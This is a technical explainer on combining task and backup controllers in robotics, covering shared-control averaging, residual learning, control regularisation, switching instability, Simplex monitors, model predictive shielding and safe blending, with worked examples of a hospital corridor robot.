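Dragan and Srinivasa argue that α should depend on how confident the robot is in its prediction. One of their measures of confidence is max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is a distance beyond which confidence is zero. With D = 0.5 m, the robot's confidence is 0.8 when its gripper is 0.1 m from the cup it expects the operator to want. "Timid" assistance keeps α small even then, and "aggressive" assistance makes it large even when the robot is unsure. In their experiments, people preferred aggressive assistance on hard tasks and were divided on easy ones.

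Researchers now apply the same average to vision-language-action models. *SAPS* (2026) compares three rules for dividing control when a person steps in while such a model is moving a robot arm: the person takes over completely, each side gets half the weight, or the weight depends on how closely the two commands agree in direction. *BlenDAgger* (2026) uses the person's interventions to train the policy further. It gives the person more control when the two commands diverge, the policy is uncertain or the person pushes hard, and it changes the weight gradually so that the person can react.

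When both controllers are automatic, the weight between them can be learned. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024) combines a learned policy with a planner that keeps within the safety limits as predicted by an approximate model of the system. A small network sets the planner's weight for each state. The weight starts close to 1, so the planner has nearly full control at first. Training changes the weight to increase the expected reward, and if the learned policy converges to the optimal one, the planner's weight falls to zero. Tian and colleagues report that the combination stayed safe during training in simulation, even when the model's parameters were wrong by more than 60%. However, a safety violation affects the weight only through the reward, so the reward has to penalise violations heavily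 enough.

Engineers like averaging partly because it produces smooth commands. If the corridor robot switches from speeding up at 0.5 m/s² to braking at 3 m/s², its acceleration changes by 3.5 m/s² in one tick, which could topple a load. If α rises from 0 to 1 over ten ticks, the change per tick is only 0.35 m/s², but at ten commands a second the robot reaches full braking almost a second later. Smoothness also helps training, which is one reason *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages a learned command with a certified safe one.

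Averaging has the drawback of creating a third controller that nobody designed. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) warns that two conflicting commands may cancel out, or that the robot may settle in a state that neither controller was meant to reach. Averaging also requires commands that vary continuously. A gripper that can only open or close has no halfway command, so averaging doesn't work for it, but a switching blend can still control it.

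### Adding a learned correction

In residual learning, the blend adds the two commands without weighting them:

u = π_hand(x) + π_learned(x)

A blended controller adds a correction, learned through reinforcement learning, to the output of a fixed controller. The fixed controller is designed by hand or is sometimes an older policy. The idea goes back at least to 1988, according to the short history in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026).

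*Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (Johannink, Bahl and colleagues, 2018) is aimed at factories, where conventional controllers follow a path well but cope badly with friction and contact, which are hard to model. In the test, an arm had to insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. The hand-designed part of the controller moved the gripper towards the gap, and the learned part reacted to the blocks. With the standing blocks aligned, the hand-designed controller alone and the combined controller each succeeded in all 20 attempts. With the blocks turned by up to 20 degrees, the hand-designed controller succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts and the combined controller in 15. Training on the real robot took under three hours.

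More recent systems need less training time. *SPARR* (Guo, Akinola and colleagues, 2026) trains a base policy for assembly in simulation, using the exact positions of the parts, and then trains a correction on the real arm from camera images. After half an hour of real-world training, the arm completed 95% to 100% of its attempts on each of ten tasks. With 20 attempts per task, even a perfect score is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14%. *ForceRFT* (2026) adds a correction, based on wrist force readings, to a frozen vision-language-action model and reports higher success rates at inserting plugs, placing rings on pegs and wiping a whiteboard.

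These experiments measured whether the robot finished the job and did not test whether it respected a limit. The correction can make a robot safer in some respects. *Residual MPC* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) added learned torques to a planner's torques for a humanoid robot. At one demanding combination of speed and turning in simulation, the robot collided with itself under the planner alone but stayed upright with the correction. Training had penalised self-collisions, so avoiding them was a soft constraint.

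The learned correction can be large. Jeon and colleagues found that the learned torques generally opposed the planner's, especially just before a foot touched the ground. Engineers usually start the correction at or near zero so that the untrained network does not destabilise the robot, but training can then increase it. Some later methods, listed in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, cap its size or penalise departures from the base policy. Others instead let the learned part change the hand-designed controller's parameters. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) points out that this weakens any safety guarantee that controller had.

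### Pulling a policy towards a reference controller

Control regularisation uses a weighted average during training to keep the learned policy near a controller that engineers already understand. Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, compute the command as

u = u_learned/(1 + λ) + λ u_ref/(1 + λ)

where u_ref comes from the reference controller. With λ = 4, the learned policy contributes a fifth of the command and the reference controller four fifths. The same u also minimises the squared distance to the learned command plus λ times the squared distance to the reference command, with both distances scaled by the policy's exploration noise. Averaging therefore has the same effect as penalising departures from the reference.

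Blending was originally meant to make training more reliable, because reinforcement learning can produce a good policy from one random seed and a useless one from the next. Averaging the learned policy with the reference controller reduces the variance that training introduces into the policy by a factor of (1 + λ)², or 25 for λ = 4. But it also biases the result towards the reference controller, whose faults the policy can then only partly correct. Cheng and colleagues' method can also vary λ during operation, raising it when the learned policy has just predicted its future reward badly.

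The tests covered balancing a pole on a cart, a car-racing simulator and recorded data from five cars following one another on a public road. In the test on recorded data, the method controlled the fourth car, with a reward that penalised fuel use, collisions and near-collisions. The reference controller was designed to stay far from the cars in front and behind. The blend worked best with λ around 4 for the pole and 5 for the car, and at those values it outperformed both the reference controller and reinforcement learning alone.

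Control regularisation also carries a limited stability guarantee. The reference controller must come from robust control theory, which designs controllers to tolerate disturbances up to a certain size. Cheng and colleagues treat the learned policy's departure from the reference as one more disturbance, and prove that the state moves into a region around the target and stays there. The radius of this region has the form

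(a + b/(1 + λ))/σ

where a grows with the error in the model of the robot, b grows with the largest possible gap between the learned and reference commands, and σ measures the robustness of the reference controller. A larger λ shrinks only the second term, so the robot is certain to converge to a point only if the model is exact and the learned policy has no influence. The theorem also requires known bounds on the model error and on the gap between the commands, and it covers only states from which the reference controller can itself stabilise the robot.

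In the pole experiments, the cart and pole stayed within such a region throughout training, and the region shrank as λ grew. But the theorem places the region around the target without regard to obstacles or people. If the theorem guarantees that the corridor robot stays within 0.5 m of its planned path, a person standing 0.4 m from that path is inside the region.

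## Why a blend keeps neither a violation budget nor a hard limit

In Gohari and colleagues' Safety Gym experiments, the blend's cost fell between the costs of its two controllers. A violation budget is a fixed number that may lie anywhere in that range. Suppose the budget is 25 per run, and the expected cost is 5 for the cautious controller and 55 for the task controller. A blend with a cost of 40 is safer than the task controller and probably gets more done than the cautious one, but it exceeds the budget by 60%. To stay within the budget, the method needs a component that targets it, which many blending rules lack.

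### Avoiding dominated choices does not cap the cost

In Gohari and colleagues' example, controller A scores (0, 1), controller B scores (2, 0), and their bandit picks B. The second score could represent safety, with 1 for a tick without a violation and 0 for a tick with one. If these scores hold for an episode of 1,000 ticks and the bandit estimates them accurately, it picks B every time. The robot then violates the limit in all 1,000 ticks, and the bandit's Pareto regret is zero.

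Giving safety more weight does not solve the problem. If an engineer multiplies the safety score by w, choosing A still loses 2 and choosing B now loses w. When w is below 2, the rule always picks B and the total cost is 1,000. When w is above 2, it always picks A and the total cost is zero. When w is exactly 2, it picks at random and violates the limit in about half the ticks, for a total cost of about 500. Safety Gymnasium's standard limit of 25 would allow B in 2.5% of the ticks, and no value of w produces that share.

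### A budget needs a calculated share

If the blend draws one controller for each whole run, the right share is easy to calculate. With expected costs of 5 and 55 and a budget of 25, the share q of runs that go to the task controller must satisfy

55q + 5(1 − q) ≤ 25

so q can be at most 0.4. The result depends on the two costs staying as they were when the engineer measured them. If a busier lobby raises the task controller's cost to 65, the same 40% share gives an expected cost of 29.

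This arithmetic fails when the blend switches during a run. The expected cost of a run is a sum over states,

C = Σ n(x) c̄(x)

where n(x) is the expected number of ticks the robot spends in state x and c̄(x) is the average cost of a tick there. When one controller drives the whole run, n and c̄ belong to that controller, and the cost of the blend is the weighted average of two known totals. When the controllers alternate, n depends on the switching rule, and each controller has to start from states that the other created.

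Blending two controllers can cause a robot to collide with someone even if neither controller would do so alone. Suppose the corridor robot's task controller drives at 1.5 m/s and brakes fully once a person is within 0.6 m, which is enough because stopping takes 0.525 m. The cautious controller speeds up to only 0.5 m/s and brakes fully once a person is within 0.3 m, which is enough because stopping from that speed takes about 0.09 m. If the blend switches from the task controller to the cautious one at 1.5 m/s, with a person standing 0.7 m ahead, the robot coasts until the gap is 0.3 m, because the cautious controller has no rule for slowing down from a speed it never reaches on its own. The robot then brakes too late and hits the person at about 1.2 m/s.

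Gohari and colleagues warn that careless switching may lead to a state that the safe controller cannot handle and that the task controller never met in training. They therefore require the bandit to avoid dominated controllers, but the bandit compares only the scores for the next tick, and at the handover in the corridor neither controller incurs a penalty on that tick.

Switching can also cause fewer violations than the weighted average, for instance if the blend uses the task controller only in empty corridors. An engineer cannot predict from the separate controllers' violations whether the blend will have more or fewer than the average, so the engineer has to measure the blend itself, and measure it again after changing the switching rule or either controller.

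### Rare collisions add up

Even a correctly calculated share limits only an average. Suppose the task controller collides in 2% of its runs, the cautious controller never collides, and the blend uses the task controller in 40% of runs. The chance of a collision is then 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 per run. Over 500 independent runs, the chance of at least one collision is

1 − (1 − 0.008)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

and the expected number of collisions is 4. A hospital robot that makes fifty trips a day completes 500 in ten days. If collisions tend to cluster on a few bad days, the chance of having at least one is lower, but the expected number is still 4.

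To bring the chance of any collision in 500 runs down to 1%, the engineer would have to use the task controller in only about one run in a thousand. The blend would then get hardly more work done than the cautious controller alone. To meet a hard limit, the engineer could not use the task controller at all.

### Averaged commands can be unsafe

Take the corridor robot at 1.5 m/s, with a person 0.5 m ahead at the moment the brakes bite. Full braking at 3 m/s² stops it in 0.375 m. If the task controller proposes holding the speed and each command gets half the weight, the robot brakes at only 1.5 m/s². It would need 0.75 m to stop, and it hits the person at

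√(1.5² − 2 × 1.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.87 m/s

Stopping within 0.5 m requires a deceleration of at least 2.25 m/s², so the blend would have to give the cautious controller three quarters of the weight at that distance, and all of it at 0.375 m.

In this case, one of the two commands was unsafe, but averaging can also fail when both are safe. Suppose a pillar is in the robot's path, and one controller proposes turning 20 degrees left while the other proposes turning 20 degrees right. The average is straight ahead, into the pillar. A blend that alternates between the two commands from tick to tick has nearly the same problem, because the robot never completes either turn.

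### Trautman's critique of linear blending

The pillar problem is central to a long-running dispute about shared control, where averaging is called linear blending. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, describes the routes the operator might want and those the robot might plan as two probability distributions. He then looks for the most probable combination, with a higher probability for routes that lie close together. If the operator's input stands for one certain intention, and the robot's routes form a single bell curve around one best route, the solution is exactly the weighted average. If either distribution has several peaks, such as one on each side of a pillar, the average is generally not the best solution.

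Trautman argues that adjusting the weights does not help. Suppose the operator steers left and the robot's planner slightly prefers the right, although both routes are safe. Roughly equal weights cause a collision, a large weight on the planner overrides the operator's safe choice, and a large weight on the operator leaves them without assistance. His alternative keeps all the planner's safe routes and chooses one close to what the operator wants. He also criticises methods that predict the operator's goal from the joystick, plan a route to it and then average that plan with the joystick input, because they count the input twice.

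In Trautman's proof, "suboptimal" means only that the average can miss the best solution as his own probability model defines it. The proof does not estimate how often the average would cause a collision, and he says he ran no experiments.

A simpler remedy would be to keep the average and add a guard that ignores unsafe human commands. In *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, Trautman (2016) accepts that such a guard would prevent a crash when a startled driver jerks the wheel, but objects that it would also reject good commands. In one of his thought experiments, a crowd is waiting for a lift. The operator hears the lift coming and steers towards a service lift behind the crowd, knowing that the way will soon clear. The guard overrides the operator because people are still in the way, and the robot gets stuck at the edge of the crowd. In another thought experiment,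 a car with a guard never merges into heavy traffic.

These objections concern lost performance. If the limit is hard and waiting is safe, a robot that waits too often is acceptable. But in that design the guard keeps the robot within the limit, and the averaging adds nothing to the guarantee.

Linear blending has done better in experiments than Trautman's argument would suggest. *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces* (Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods with ten able-bodied volunteers driving a simulated wheelchair. The linear blend gave the planner more weight as the wheelchair approached an obstacle. The table shows the average number of collisions when volunteers drove with a breath-operated switch and with a set of switches in the headrest.

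| Interface | No assistance | Linear blending | Trautman's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breath switch | 29.0 | 9.4 | 5.4 |
| Headrest switches | 8.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

Neither method eliminated collisions, and Ezeh and colleagues conclude that the two performed similarly. Trautman's method always executes one of the planner's own commands, so it can only be as safe as the planner, whose map was too coarse for the tightest passages. The experiment was also a limited test of his idea, because it modelled the driver's intention as at most a single bell curve. According to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), many probabilistic methods make the same simplification.

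Other results are mixed. *Probabilistic vs linear blending approaches to shared control for wheelchair driving* (2017) reports that Trautman's approach was safer than linear blending, particularly for novices. But Robohub's *Shared control for wheelchairs* describes a weighted blend that avoided all collisions when 30 people with disabilities tried it in a rehabilitation hospital. This is good evidence that averaging can help, though if each person's session counts as one independent trial, the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision in nearly one session in ten.

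Some designers now avoid averaging. In *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, Loke, Goh and colleagues build on a commercial system that caps the driver's command near obstacles and drop-offs. When the cap is severe, their algorithm compares 21 headings within a 120-degree cone around the driver's own. It follows the one that scores best on safety and closeness to the driver's command combined, so it never steers halfway between two routes.

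### Switching between stable controllers can destabilise the robot

A controller is stable, in the sense used here, if it brings the robot back to its target, such as a planned path, after a disturbance. Switching between two stable controllers can nevertheless drive the robot further and further away. TU Delft's *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems*, a set of lecture slides, gives a standard example in which two numbers, x₁ and x₂, describe the deviation from the target. Under the first controller they change at the rates

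ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 10x₂ and ẋ₂ = −100x₁ − x₂

and under the second at the rates

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 100x₂ and ẋ₂ = −10x₁ − x₂

Either controller alone makes the state spiral in towards zero. The first spiral is tall and narrow, and the second is low and wide. If the first controller acts whenever x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs and the second whenever they have the same sign, each acts only during the quarter turns in which its spiral leads away from zero. Starting from (1, 0), the first controller takes the state to about (0, −3.0), and the second takes it from there to about (−9.1, 0). A full turn takes a fifth of a second and leaves the deviation 82 times as large as at the start. If the two controllers were swapped, the state would return to zero faster than under either one alone.

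A smooth handover does not necessarily prevent instability. *Instability in the simplest class of continuous switched linear systems* describes systems that become unstable even though their motion does not change abruptly at the switch.

Averaging two controllers' commands can also destabilise a robot. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) gives two controllers for a system with three state variables. Each alone reduces any deviation to exactly zero within three ticks. If the system receives the average of their commands, most deviations grow by a factor of about 2.24 per tick on average, or roughly 3,000 over ten ticks. *Convergence and sample complexity of gradient methods* (2019) gives a milder example, in which the average of two stabilising controllers remains stable but can come arbitrarily close to instability.

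Engineers can rule out instability from switching by finding a common Lyapunov function, a measure of the deviation that shrinks under both controllers. The state then returns to its target under any switching pattern. They can also require each controller to run for a minimum time before switching. *Stability of bimodal planar linear switched systems* (2021) cites a proof that a long enough minimum always exists if each linear system is stable on its own. In the spiral example, about 1.2 seconds is enough. But the corridor robot travels 1.8 m in that time at full speed, so enforcing this minimum could keep the cautious controller from braking for a person.

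Testing a few switching patterns cannot reliably replace such a proof. *Sensitivity to switching rates in stochastically switched ODEs* (2013) examines random switching between two stable systems whose average is also stable, and constructs examples that alternate between settling and diverging any number of times as the switching rate increases. A blend that behaves well at one rate may therefore fail at a slightly higher or lower one. In *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability*, Morris (2025) constructs a system with four state variables that settles under every repeating switching pattern but not under a certain pattern that never exactly repeats, so even testing every repeating pattern would miss the problem.

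### Low average regret permits early violations

A blend that learns while the robot works has to make some of its mistakes during that work. Gohari and colleagues proved a √T log T regret bound for their bandit, so its average regret per tick tends to zero, but its total regret can keep growing. If each unit of regret corresponded to one violation and the constant in the bound were 1, the bound would allow about 920 violations in the first 10,000 ticks (about 17 minutes at ten ticks a second) and 13,800 in the first million (about 28 hours).

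The actual constant is larger. With the settings from the paper's experiments, two numbers describing each context and a 95% confidence level, the formula in the proof gives a bound of about 4,800 for the first 1,000 ticks. Under the same settings, regret cannot exceed 3 per tick, or 3,000 in total, so the theorem rules out no possible amount of regret in the first episode.

If a robot injures someone in its first hour and never again, its average violation rate still tends to zero. Early violations may be acceptable if the robot learns in simulation, or if a violation only makes a shelf arrive late. To respect a hard limit from the first control step, the robot needs to know which commands are safe before it tries them.

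### Where a blend can meet a limit

Blending can suit soft constraints when a separate mechanism enforces the budget. For costs that build up in small steps, such as energy use, a simple counter can do this. Suppose a delivery robot may use 25 units of energy per trip, no tick uses more than 0.1, and the cautious controller can finish the trip from any state with at most 5. The robot can use any blend until the counter reaches 19.9, then switch to the cautious controller for the rest of the trip. It uses at most 19.9 + 0.1 + 5 = 25 units on every trip, not just on average, provided the 5 is a worst-case figure. A counter cannot prevent collisions in the same way, because the first collision already breaks the limit.

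Averaging also preserves some hard limits on the command itself. A set is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, note that if the permitted commands form a convex set, any weighted average of two controllers' permitted commands is also permitted. For example, if the corridor robot's acceleration must lie between −3 and 3 m/s², no average of two permitted accelerations can break that limit. The same holds for a cap on speed in any direction. Residual learning adds commands instead of averaging them, so it can break the limit: two permitted accelerations of 2 m/s² add up to 4 m/s².

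The convexity condition can also cover collisions, but only if the safe commands in the current state form a convex set and both controllers choose from it. With the person 0.5 m away, any two constant decelerations between 2.25 and 3 m/s² have a safe average. The condition fails when steering around a pillar because the safe angles form two separate ranges. It also requires the task controller to propose a safe command every time, and the robot would then be safe without the blend. If the task controller may propose an unsafe command, a fixed weight doesn't guarantee a safe result, so the weight has to depend on the state and reach full braking in time.

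## Switching and blending with a verified backup controller

A state-dependent weight can reach full braking in time only if some component checks at every tick whether full braking could still save the robot. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha of the University of Illinois set out in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, has such a component. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation from Sha's group, describes Simplex as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second. Simplex chooses one controller at a time, as a switching blend does, but engineers first prove where the backup controller works, and the robot may use the task controller only inside that region.

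### The parts of Simplex

Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides named after Sha's paper, goes through the design part by part:

- The task controller does the job. It can be a neural network or anything else that is hard to verify, and it runs on standard industrial hardware.
- The backup controller gives up performance for simplicity. Engineers pick a classical, well-understood design that they can verify, and run it on a minimal operating system and fault-tolerant hardware.
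- The recovery region is the set of states from which the backup controller provably keeps the robot within its limits and brings it back to its target.
- The monitor checks the robot's state against the recovery region and decides which controller's command reaches the motors.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose programmers have a slow program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. A small checker ensures that the fast program only rearranges the list, then tests whether the result is in order, which is much quicker than sorting. If the fast program is wrong or late, the slow one sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

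Before the robot executes a motor command, a monitor can test whether the backup controller could still recover from the state that the command leads to. If it could, the robot executes the command, even if it is a poor one. The monitor cannot test whether the command is correct, because nobody can say in general whether a given acceleration is the correct one.

The unverified part can be a person instead of software, as in Sha's example of an infusion pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. Sha also cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the region that the simpler one can handle.

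According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally used Simplex to test new controllers and to update control software while a system was running. More recently, they have used neural networks as the task controller. This works because the proof doesn't involve the task controller. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, verification gets no harder when that controller becomes more complex, and engineers don't need to repeat it when they change the controller. A hospital could retrain its delivery robot's network every week without redoing the proof.

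The proof depends on three conditions that Sha lists: faults in the unverified software must not corrupt the monitor or the backup controller, the backup controller must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers assumed could occur.

### Computing the recovery region

The monitor has to act before the robot reaches a limit, so Sha's method finds a smaller region inside the limits with a Lyapunov function,

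V(x) = xᵀPx

where x is the deviation from the target and P is a matrix of numbers that an optimiser chooses. V is zero at the target and never rises while the backup controller is in control. The states with V(x) ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid, and a robot that starts inside it under the backup controller stays inside. The optimiser looks for the largest such ellipsoid that fits within the limits. Where no precise model exists, as in many chemical plants, Foo notes that engineers may have to map the region by experiment.

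The ellipsoid also prevents the state from spiralling outwards without limit, which can happen when a system switches between two stable controllers. The task controller may push the state outwards, but the backup controller takes over near the edge and V stops rising. This guarantees safety but not task performance, since the robot may still oscillate inside the ellipsoid and never settle on its target.

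The monitor acts only once per update period, so it has to check one period ahead. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), it switches to the backup controller when the system is in danger of leaving the safe region within the next period.

Designers must decide when the task controller gets control back. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup controller in the traditional design keeps control permanently. A hospital robot would then stay parked after the backup's first intervention. Phan and colleagues instead return control to the neural network and retrain it so that the backup intervenes less often. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor switches back once the system is safe and stable. If the monitor switches back too soon, the two controllers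 may alternate rapidly at the edge of the region, so designers often require extra margin before the switch.

One such system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), saved an F-16 student pilot in May 2016. Hobbs and colleagues report that he passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up. In such a recovery, Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot only once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

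### Model predictive shielding

An ellipsoid computed in advance suits a machine whose surroundings stay the same. In a hospital corridor the obstacles move, so their positions have to be part of the state, and the work of checking every state can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, avoids most of this work by checking only the state the robot is about to enter. At each tick, the method takes these steps:

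1. Ask the learned policy for a command, and compute the state x′ that the command would lead to.
2. Simulate the backup controller from x′ for up to N ticks.
3. If the simulated robot reaches an invariant state, such as standing still in a safe place, without breaking a limit on the way, call x′ recoverable and execute the learned policy's command.
4. Otherwise, discard that command and execute the backup controller's command from the current state.

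The corridor robot is moving at 1.5 m/s towards a standing person, with ten control ticks a second. It needs 0.525 m to stop, including the distance it covers during the 0.1 s delay. With 0.70 m free, the learned policy outputs a command to hold the speed. That would leave 0.55 m at the next tick, which is still enough to stop, so the robot carries on. At 0.55 m the policy outputs the same command, but following it would leave only 0.40 m, so the backup controller brakes instead and the robot stops 2.5 cm from the person.

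Bastani proves safety by induction. The robot starts in an invariant state, which is recoverable by definition. If the robot executes the learned policy's command from a recoverable state, the next state is recoverable because the simulation has just confirmed it. If it executes the backup controller's command instead, it moves one tick along a recovery that works, so the next state is also recoverable. Every later state is therefore recoverable, and no recoverable state breaks a limit.

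The backup controller in this proof has two parts. An equilibrium policy, which needs its own proof, holds the robot in an invariant state. A recovery policy brings the robot to that state, and it can be another neural network with no proof. If the recovery policy is bad, the simulation fails more often and the robot moves less, but it stays safe. The method also counts a simulation that runs out of time as a failure, with the same result. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) likewise replaces the advance proof of the backup controller with checks at run time. In its case study, F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

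Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that had to move slowly to the right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. In runs as long as those in training, the learned policy kept the pole within the limit without a shield and earned more reward than the shielded version. In runs five times as long, the unshielded policy's safety rate fell to essentially zero, while the shielded version kept the pole within the limit in every state it visited. A shield without a recovery policy was just as safe, but the cart hardly moved.

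These results come from a setting with known physics, no random disturbances and accurate perception of obstacles. Even so, Bastani approximated the cart's physics with polynomials to find the invariant states, so the theorem did not strictly cover the experiment. Hobbs and colleagues add that a simulation checks the limits only at separate points in time, so the robot could in principle break one between checks. Shorter time steps or a small safety margin address this.

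### What frequent interventions cost

Foo's slides suggest that the backup controller will not restrict the task controller, because the task controller's stable region is usually smaller than the backup's. This may be true of a well-designed conventional controller, but a policy that is still learning explores widely and often reaches the edge of the backup's stable region.

Interventions can be abrupt. Hobbs and colleagues mention that they can wear the motors, interrupt onboard equipment and make passengers uncomfortable. People may also lose patience. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Its designers therefore measured when pilots would pull up on their own, and counted an intervention as a nuisance if it came with 1.5 seconds or more to spare. Hospital staff may well react similarly to a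 robot that keeps stopping unnecessarily.

Interventions also disrupt learning. When the backup controller overrides the network, the result no longer depends on what the network proposed. Different unsafe proposals all lead to the same braking, so the training algorithm gets no information about which was nearly right. Cao and colleagues demonstrated this with a cart and pole whose backup controller steered towards one position while the task required another. When the two positions were 0.1 or 0.2 m apart, the number of interventions fell at first but stopped falling after about 20,000 steps. Around the same time, the critic's prediction errors rose sharply.

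Mixing the two commands gradually can avoid the sudden change that a switch causes. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) uses a weighted mix for this reason, because devices such as pacemakers are sensitive to sudden changes in control. But robots following the averaged commands in the previous section still hit people, even though those commands were just as smooth, so the weight has to satisfy a further condition.

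### When a blend is as safe as a switch

van Wijk and colleagues describe a method they call safe blending, which they credit to Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*. The command is again a weighted average,

u = (1 − α(x)) u_task + α(x) u_backup

but the weight now depends on how much room the backup controller has left. To find out, the robot simulates the backup manoeuvre from its current state. The margin m(x) is the smallest gap to any limit during that manoeuvre, or the margin by which the manoeuvre ends in a known invariant set, whichever is less. States with m(x) ≥ 0 form a controlled invariant set. One possible weight is

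α(x) = exp(−η max(m(x), 0))

where η sets how close to the edge the backup controller begins to matter. For the corridor robot, if its brakes respond at once, m is the distance that would be left over after a full stop. With η = 10 per metre, the backup controller gets 14% of the weight when 0.2 m would be left over, 61% at 0.05 m and all of it at zero.

To leave it, the robot would have to cross the set's boundary, where m(x) = 0. The weight there is 1, so the motors receive exactly the backup controller's command. That controller keeps the robot inside the set from any state in it, including those on the boundary, so the robot cannot leave.

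The task controller can be anything, provided that the combined command doesn't jump as the state changes, and only the weight's value on the boundary of the set matters.

The proof also treats time as continuous. A robot with ten ticks a second can cross the boundary between ticks, particularly if the weight rises steeply. Suppose η is 50 per metre, the brakes respond at once, and the task controller keeps commanding a steady 1.5 m/s. At a tick with 0.40 m free, the margin is 0.025 m and the weight is 0.29, so the robot brakes at only 0.86 m/s² until the next tick. By then it has 0.254 m left but needs 0.333 m to stop, so even full braking ends in a collision at about 0.69 m/s. The weight must therefore reach 1 a tick early, just as a Simplex monitor must switch a tick early.

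Singletary and colleagues showed that the computation can run on small hardware. They used a 10-gram microcontroller to keep a piloted racing drone inside a virtual fence at more than 100 km/h, with only small changes to the pilot's commands.

### Oscillation and the optimally interpolated controller

Blending can keep a robot safe but make it oscillate near the safety boundary. van Wijk and colleagues (October 2025) show this with a double integrator, a simple model of a vehicle that moves along a straight line and is controlled by setting its acceleration between −1 and 1. The task controller always accelerates at full power towards a wall, and the backup controller always does so away from it. Under the blended controller, the vehicle never hit the wall but oscillated in front of it.

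In a second simulation, an aircraft flew at 200 m/s. Its task controller steered it towards a target far beyond a virtual fence, and its backup controller flew a steady circle. The blend kept the aircraft from crossing the fence, but the weight kept jumping between 0 and 1, and the aircraft rolled from side to side. A delivery robot that behaved like this beside a queue of patients would be unpleasant for them, even if it never touched anyone.

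The optimally interpolated controller, which van Wijk and colleagues propose instead, calculates the weight at every moment. It uses the smallest weight for which no margin along the backup manoeuvre shrinks faster than a set rate, and this permitted rate falls to zero as the margin does. Each margin i gives a condition of the form

aᵢ + bᵢα ≥ 0

Here aᵢ is positive if the task controller's command alone respects the permitted rate, and bᵢ is how much the backup controller's command would improve the rate over the task controller's. The smallest weight that satisfies every condition is the largest value of −aᵢ/bᵢ among the conditions with bᵢ > 0, or zero if all those values are negative, so the robot can compute it without an iterative solver. van Wijk and colleagues prove that with suitable permitted rates a weight of 1 always satisfies the conditions, so a solution always exists. They also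 prove that the robot stays in the controlled invariant set.

A simplified version for the corridor uses a single margin, the distance m left over after a full stop, and lets it shrink by at most κm per second. If the task controller proposes holding the speed v, the margin shrinks at v(1 − α), so the smallest permitted weight is

α = 1 − κm/v, or zero if this is negative

With κ = 3 per second and v = 1.5 m/s, the task controller has full control while m is at least 0.5 m. The backup controller gets half the weight at 0.25 m and all of it at zero. If the task controller's own command had slowed the robot, the required weight would have been smaller, but the exponential weight would have been the same because it depends only on the margin.

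In both simulations, the oscillation disappeared. The method also requires less computation than the control barrier function programs covered in the next section. For the aircraft, it solved 24 differential equations at each step, compared with 72 for the corresponding program. However, it considers only commands on the straight line between the two controllers' commands. If a robot could stay safe by steering slightly, without braking, the method can't choose that command unless one of the controllers outputs it. The tests were all simulations, with a model that matched the simulated vehicle.

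### AutoSafe

Cao and colleagues (June 2026) bring blending and Simplex together in a method called AutoSafe, which is meant for policies that go on learning while they control the robot. Its backup controller multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, and its certified set is an ellipsoid of the kind Sha used. The monitor computes a normalised margin, written s here, which is 1 well inside the set and 0 at the edge where the backup controller must take over. The backup controller's weight is

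α = (exp(p(1 − s)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1)

A small addition to the policy network sets the sharpness p for each state, between 1 and 25. At s = 0.5, the backup controller gets 38% of the weight if p is 1 and practically none if p is 25. At s = 0.1, it gets 85% and 8%. Blending multiplies the whole learned command by 1 − α, including its random exploration, so exploration also shrinks as the robot approaches the edge.

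Training adjusts p to earn more reward, so p by itself offers no protection. In the cart-pole experiments, p rose when the backup controller's target conflicted with the task, which gave the backup controller less influence inside the set. A hard trigger provides the protection. If the monitor finds a margin of zero or less, it sets the weight to 1 and the robot executes only the backup controller's command.

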